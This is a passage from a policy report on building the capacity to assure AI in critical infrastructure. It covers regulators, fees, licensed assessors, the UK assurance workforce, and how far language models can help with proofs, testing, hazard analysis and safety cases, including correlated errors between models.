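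A central regulator would help infrastructure most by obtaining test results and training information from developers and passing them to the power, rail and nuclear regulators. It would be a poor replacement for those regulators because most of the evidence about load shedding, for example, concerns the grid and its staff.

### Pooled experts, industry fees and licensed assessors

Regulators could also share specialists. Suppose four of them can each afford two people who understand machine learning. Each pair would have to cover language models, statistics, mathematical verification and control systems, and one resignation would halve the team. A shared team of eight could have two people for each subject. But somebody would have to decide who goes first when the rail and energy regulators both need help in the same month. The shared specialists would also know little about any one plant,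 so they would have to work alongside its regular inspectors.

AISI could host such a team, which would require less legislation than creating a new regulator. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, and staff assessing a railway camera would be unavailable to test new frontier models.

Hiring more people requires more money. CAISI's appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three years while the models it tests have become far more capable. A bill before Congress would raise this to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer reports that a House spending ceiling was also an obstacle.

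Fees on industry could avoid this kind of limit. The NRC and ONR already recover most of their costs from the companies they regulate, so the fees from a large application can pay for its review. Fees on developers would make sense for tests of a general-purpose model, because one set of results could serve thousands of customers. Fees on operators are harder to justify for small water companies, which might avoid any use of AI that required a review. A regulator that depends on fees may also become reluctant to lose the companies that pay them. Fees would not solve the recruitment problem if government pay rules still kept the regulator from offering competitive salaries.

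Private assessors can offer those salaries. Under the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, CAISSI would license and oversee independent organisations that audit models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a British version. AISI would help set the requirements for assessors, including those who work on critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that meet them.

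Licensing could add capacity faster than government hiring if enough qualified people exist outside government. The objection is that the developer or operator chooses and pays the assessor, and may prefer one who asks fewer questions. AP notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. The American draft would require developers to have a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

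The transmission company's regulator could set stricter terms by appointing the assessor itself, charging the company for the work and requiring the supplier to provide the model and its test records as a condition of use. It should occasionally repeat some of an assessor's tests to check whether the licence is a reliable sign of good work. The regulator would need a few specialists of its own to do this, so private assessors can reduce the number of experts it needs but cannot replace them all.

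## The people who do assurance, and how far AI can help them

A team needs several kinds of expertise to assess the load-shedding network, whether its members work for a regulator, the transmission company or a private firm. The table shows what each kind adds. The times are rough estimates for someone who already has a relevant degree.

| Competence | What it adds to the assessment | Time to acquire |
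|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Judges whether the hazard log is complete and the evidence supports the claims | 5 years or more of real projects |
| Machine learning | Checks how the developers trained the network and whether the test data stayed hidden | 2 to 4 years |
| Statistics | Works out how many independent disturbances the tests contain and what failure rate they support | 1 to 3 years |
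| Knowledge of the plant | Knows which generators disconnect early and which lines can fail together | 5 to 10 years on one kind of plant |
| Security | Finds ways an intruder could alter the readings or the settings | 3 to 5 years |
| Law and standards | Establishes what the AI Act and the grid code require | Months for one set of rules |

Someone who acquired all six in turn would need at least 16 years, and by then their knowledge of machine learning would probably be out of date. Ordinary careers don't encourage the combination either. A protection engineer may spend twenty years on one region's grid without ever training a neural network, while a machine learning specialist may never see a substation. They also use the same words differently. To a machine learning developer, for example, validation usually means comparing candidate networks on data kept out of training, not checking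 that the requirements are right.

Assessors therefore work in teams, but a team can still miss a mistake if the member who sees it isn't the one who would recognise it. Suppose the developers deleted all frequency readings below 48 Hz from the training data because the readings looked like sensor faults. A machine learning specialist might accept this as ordinary data cleaning. A grid engineer would recognise the readings as signs of a real near-collapse, but might never open the cleaning script. The team needs someone who knows enough about both subjects to show the grid engineer the deleted readings.

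An assessor also needs independent judgement. Training cannot guarantee this, because independence depends partly on who pays the assessor. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 article by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, reports that many assurance providers offer to fix the weaknesses they find. This is convenient for the client, but the provider may later have to assess its own fixes.

### What the British figures count

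*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in Britain and employ 12,572 people in this work. Only 84 specialise in it. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that also sell other services, and 33 companies that assure the AI they use themselves.

In DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the minister's foreword refers to 524 companies "operating in the market", but the introduction estimates that there are 161 "UK-based" assurance firms. The roadmap attributes the 161 to the 2024 report, which gives only the 524, and DSIT does not reconcile the two numbers. The larger figure most likely includes foreign firms that sell in Britain, so the difference is not evidence that the market shrank.

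Specialised firms and AI developers account for 96% of the workforce. The other 215 firms have about 500 assurance staff between them, or two to three each. A company that already inspects railway signals or pressure vessels would presumably count as diversified, so the firms that know physical equipment best may have very few people working on AI. The count excludes universities and non-profits, including the University of York, where researchers developed AMLAS.

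Much of the work has little to do with safety engineering. DSIT found that suppliers sell either technical tools for testing AI or advice, training and help with procedures. It also found that smaller providers tend to offer fairly hands-off audits of governance. A governance auditor might check that the load-shedding supplier has an AI policy, a named person responsible for the network and a process for complaints, while a safety assessor has to decide whether the grid's frequency will stay above 48.5 Hz. Both jobs are useful, but someone who can audit governance may not know how to begin a safety assessment.

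The specialised firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. techUK listed defence, finance, health and social care, justice and education as the safety-critical and highly regulated sectors that increasingly ask for independent checks. Neither list includes power or water. An assessor who spends five years testing lending models for unfair treatment of applicants learns a lot about data and statistics but nothing about generators.

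DSIT's count of 12,572 people does not list safety assessors separately, so the number of people in Britain who could assess a learned component in a protection system is unknown. It is probably a small fraction of that total.

### Is there a shortage?

A headcount cannot show whether there are too few assessors. Figures on unfilled jobs, pay and waiting times would be better evidence, but DSIT has mostly published what employers told it. Assurance firms, especially small ones, said they struggle to attract and keep people with the right skills. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

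*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from defence, based on 15 interviews with government representatives and companies. One interviewee described "pockets of excellence" in the armed forces' testing of technology generally, but others called the forces' AI assurance immature. Several said outside firms were essential because defence lacks the skills and resources to do all the work itself. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, had skilled staff before there was much of a market for assurance, and still do most of it in-house.

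An organisation that hires outside firms still needs its own expertise. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees wanted the government to set the criteria, contractors to test against them, and the government to check the result. An infrastructure operator that worked this way would need staff who could write good criteria and recognise a bad test. Testing can also pass through more than one outside organisation, as when the police gave independent testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

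Weak demand may also keep the workforce small. DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries found that 94% were familiar with performance testing, but only 37% with model cards and 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Just 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems comply with existing British regulations. Companies are unlikely to buy a service they have not heard of, and without customers an assurance firm has little reason to spend years training people.

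*Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by Frontier Economics, which sized the market for DSIT, gives four reasons why supply and demand for AI assurance are both too low. Buyers and sellers have unequal information, nobody knows how the AI market will develop, firms fail to coordinate, and some of the benefit of assurance goes to people who did not pay for it. The last reason applies to load shedding. If the transmission company pays for a thorough assessment that uncovers a fault in its supplier's network, every other company using that network benefits. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

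Frontier Economics estimates that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could contribute £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continues. The government's roadmap puts the 2035 figure at £18.8 billion if the government can remove the barriers to AI adoption. If each worker kept producing the same value, reaching the lower forecast would take about 81,000 people and reaching the higher one about 234,000. To reach 234,000, the workforce would have to grow by roughly 30% every year for 11 years, and there is not yet agreement on what newcomers should learn.

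### Britain's plan for a profession

The roadmap identifies four barriers: customers cannot tell good assurance from bad, skilled people are hard to find, assessors often cannot get the information they need, and developers and assessors have few places to work together on new methods. On quality, DSIT notes that existing certificates in AI assurance are hard to judge and that no body accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) issues one.

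DSIT considered three ways to improve quality.

| Model | What receives the certificate or accreditation | Main difficulty, according to DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | A person, for skills and qualifications | It needs courses and qualifications that are not yet in place |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit or performance test | It is slow and costly, and may suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't |
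| Accreditation | A firm, for competence and impartiality | There are few standards to accredit firms against |

DSIT chose to begin with professionalisation because it thinks the market is too immature for the other two. This is reasonable when methods are changing quickly, since a competent person can adopt a better method while a certificate stays tied to the old one. But certifying a person provides the weakest evidence about any particular job. The transmission company would know that its assessor had passed an examination, but not whether the assessor had tested the network on enough independent disturbances. DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the plan.

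UKAS is nevertheless developing a scheme to accredit bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. This will help buyers find someone competent to audit a supplier's procedures.

To build the profession, the government set up the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which it announced in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, leads it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five areas of work, with these results due in the first year:

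- a framework of skills and competences;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering practitioners;
- requirements for the information that assessors need;
- recommendations on data standards and on matching other countries' schemes;
- recommendations on how the profession should grow.

techUK's *One year on* (2026), written for a conference that September, describes the code, the skills framework and the information map as still in progress. It says the sector still has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. After three months this is hardly surprising, but it means that the consortium has not yet changed what a buyer can ask for. Certification of individuals would come later, probably starting with AI auditors.

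The larger worry for infrastructure is that the framework may leave out functional safety, the discipline behind IEC 61508. BCS says the group working on skills should consider existing frameworks in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit, and the government's own list adds software development and privacy. Neither list includes functional safety, although it already has experienced assessors and decades of practice in judging whether equipment is safe enough. None of the consortium's eight founding members runs a power, water or rail network, though its observers or industry advisory group may include some that do. If the framework follows the current market, Britain could certify thousands of AI auditors but have hardly anyone able to assess the load-shedding network.

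This would be easy to correct. The framework could have a common core and a separate specialism for safety-critical systems, much as the UK Cyber Security Council recognises specialisms within cyber security. An experienced railway or process safety assessor could then qualify by studying machine learning and statistics, which takes less time than training from scratch.

Funding is also modest. The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new methods, with a first round in spring 2026. In September, techUK still described the fund as opening for applications, although the National Physical Laboratory's Centre for AI Measurement had launched to pursue the fund's objectives. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports that the government announced £200 million at about the same time, about 18 times as much, to train businesses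 and help them adopt AI.

### How many assessors infrastructure might need

Suppose a country's infrastructure operators have 400 AI systems that need a proper safety assessment, and each assessment takes 60 person-days. Assessing every system once a year would take 24,000 person-days, so the country would need 120 full-time assessors who each spend 200 days a year on assessments. If suppliers release a new version of each system every six months and every version needs the full assessment, the country would need 240 assessors.

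Even 240 is only about 2% of the workforce DSIT counted, but the problem is harder than that makes it look because the 60 days require different people. The table gives one plausible split for assessing all 400 systems once a year.

| Competence | Days per assessment | Full-time people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | 20 | 40 |
| Machine learning | 15 | 30 |
| Knowledge of the plant | 10 | 20 |
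| Security | 7 | 14 |
| Statistics | 5 | 10 |
| Law and standards | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 120 |

If the country has only 20 of the 30 machine learning specialists, it can complete 266 assessments a year, no matter how many lawyers and safety engineers it has. The table also groups the 20 plant specialists together, but a specialist in railway signalling cannot stand in for one in water treatment. An equal split among power, water, rail and communications would leave five for each.

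Money would help most in recruiting machine learning specialists, because they already exist and employers can outbid one another for them. Plant knowledge takes years to learn, but many engineers already have it, and some would take this work if it offered them a career. Within two or three years, a programme that taught machine learning to 50 experienced safety and plant engineers could significantly increase the number of people able to do this work.

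Other employers will want the same people. From 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. The European infrastructure duties begin in December 2027, and suppliers may assess themselves but will need competent staff to do it. techUK also reports rising demand from investors who want evidence before they buy a company, insurers deciding what to cover, and procurement teams writing contracts.

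Audits of developers could make it especially hard for infrastructure operators to hire specialists. If auditing five developers took six machine learning specialists each for a year, the audits would employ 30, as many as the whole illustrative programme of 400 systems. Developers can pay more than a water company, and many specialists would find a frontier model more interesting than a pump controller. The audits would help operators only if the auditors published results relevant to how operators use the models.

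### Where AI's work is cheap to check

Assessors spend much of their day reading, cross-checking and writing, which language models do quickly, so AI could reduce the shortage of assessors. How much it helps depends largely on how long a person takes to check the AI's work.

Machine-checked proof is the assurance work best suited to AI help. A language model can write a proof that a conventional program never breaks a stated rule, and a small, trusted program can then check every step, so the proof's author doesn't need to be reliable. ARIA changed direction in 2025 partly because it expected general-purpose models to soon be good at writing these proofs, which has always been slow and needed rare specialists.

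People still have to check what the proof proves. Suppose a model writes the rule "if the frequency is below 48.8 Hz and above 49 Hz, the relay opens the breaker". No frequency can be both, so the rule is true of every relay, even a broken one, and the proof checker would accept the proof. A grid engineer would spot this example in seconds, but might miss a contradiction between a rule on page 4 and another on page 60.

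AI can also search for failures. It could invent thousands of disturbances, run them in the company's simulator and report the ones in which the network let the frequency fall too far. An engineer would need to examine only those cases, to confirm that they could really happen. A confirmed failure is useful whether a person or an AI found it. If the search finds nothing, the company learns much less, because the AI may have tried thousands of variations on the same storm. The company also can't estimate a failure rate from the results, since the AI did not draw its disturbances from the operational profile.

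The software around a neural network needs ordinary tests, which language models can help write. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, had language models write extra tests for Instagram's code. Of these tests, 75% could be built and run, 57% passed reliably and 25% reached code that existing tests had missed. A program automatically discarded tests that failed any of these checks, so engineers saw only the rest. In later trials, engineers accepted 73% of the recommendations.

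That filter reduces the work the method takes, but it also limits what the tests can find, because it keeps only tests that the current program passes. If a relay's code waits two seconds when it should wait 0.2, the filter discards a test that expects 0.2 seconds and keeps one that expects two. Such tests are good at catching accidental changes in the next version, but they cannot show that the present version meets its requirements.

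### Hazard analysis and safety cases

No program can check whether a list of hazards is complete. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT for a standard form of hazard analysis on a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT was not reliable enough without human intervention, but a carefully designed exchange between it and a person could produce better results than those of human experts.

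Models in 2026 are much more capable than ChatGPT was in 2023, so its performance then is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Scoring the results is still difficult. Experts produce different lists of hazards for the same system, and a hazard on only one list may be an important discovery or a waste of time. To measure how many real hazards an analyst missed, researchers need a system whose hazards are already well known, and descriptions of such a system may have been in a language model's training data.

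The length of a model's list of hazards is also a practical problem. Suppose the model suggests 200 hazards for the load-shedding network and 40 are worth recording. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to judge each suggestion, sorting all 200 takes 50 hours, or more than six working days. This does not save labour, but it may still be a good use of time if the engineer would otherwise have overlooked three serious hazards.

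Language models can draft safety cases as well. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) compared GPT-4's arguments with existing safety cases and found them moderately accurate and fairly close in meaning to the originals. This shows that the model had learned what a safety case looks like. The danger for the company is that the model can write a fluent argument whether or not good evidence supports it. The safety case for the Nimrod failed partly because its writers treated it as paperwork, and AI can produce paperwork with almost no effort.

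A model can write a plausible paragraph explaining how the developers dealt with two sensors failing together, even if they never considered it. The company could let AI arrange and cross-reference existing records but forbid using it to supply reasons that no engineer gave.

Using AI to find flaws in a safety case seems more promising than using it to write one. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) used language models to look for defeaters in the safety arguments for two systems. The models found known defeaters and some plausible new ones. If a model flags that the agreed list of losses omits the two hillside lines, an engineer can check the list. But when it finds no further defeaters, nobody knows whether the argument is sound or the model missed something. An assessor should therefore investigate the objections an AI raises, but give little weight to it finding none.

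None of these experiments measured how often a team using AI misses a serious hazard at a working plant, and there are hardly any such figures for human assessors either.

### When the author and the reviewer share a blind spot

Suppose a supplier uses a language model to write its hazard analysis, and the assessor uses another to review it. Each model, working alone, overlooks 10% of serious hazards. If their misses are independent, 1% of serious hazards get past both. If the second model misses half of the hazards that the first one missed, 5% get past both, which is another case of common-cause failure.

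Different AI models are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An assessor who chooses a different supplier's model therefore gains less independence than they might expect, and the problem may not disappear as models improve.

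This supports the ordinary engineering advice to check a system with something that works differently, as the fixed rules in *OperAItor* did.

Human reviewers can lose their independence as well. Once an AI has listed ten problems, the assessor may check those ten and stop looking for others. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions made a similar mistake. The assessor can reduce this risk by writing down an opinion before opening the AI's report, but must then do much of the review without help, which takes back some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

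People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR study, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden on each. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools would probably do better, but an assurance firm should still time its own staff before it tells a regulator that AI has doubled its capacity.

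Of the 60 days in the illustrative assessment, 25 might go on documents, 15 on tests, and 20 on site visits, discussions and final judgement. If AI cut the time spent on documents and tests by three-quarters, after counting the time needed to check its work, the assessment would take 30 days. The country could then assess its 400 systems twice a year with 120 people instead of 240. But AI also helps suppliers write and release software faster. If they released four versions a year instead of two, the country would need 240 people again.

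AI may also reduce the supply of future assessors. Junior engineers learn the job by tracing requirements, reading old incident reports and finding small errors in other people's hazard logs. These are the tasks firms will most want to automate. A firm that stops giving them to juniors will save money for several years, then have nobody ready to replace the senior assessors who check the AI. It could keep some of this work as training, as pilots practise landings an autopilot could perform, but somebody would have to pay for it.

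The transmission company can find out fairly cheaply whether an AI reviewer is worth using. It could take an old safety case, insert 20 realistic faults and give copies to the AI, an experienced assessor, and another assessor working with the AI. It should record the false alarms and the hours as well as the faults found. If the AI found 18 of the 20, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the AI catches at least 72% of faults like these. The test would also cover only faults that someone at the company had already thought of.
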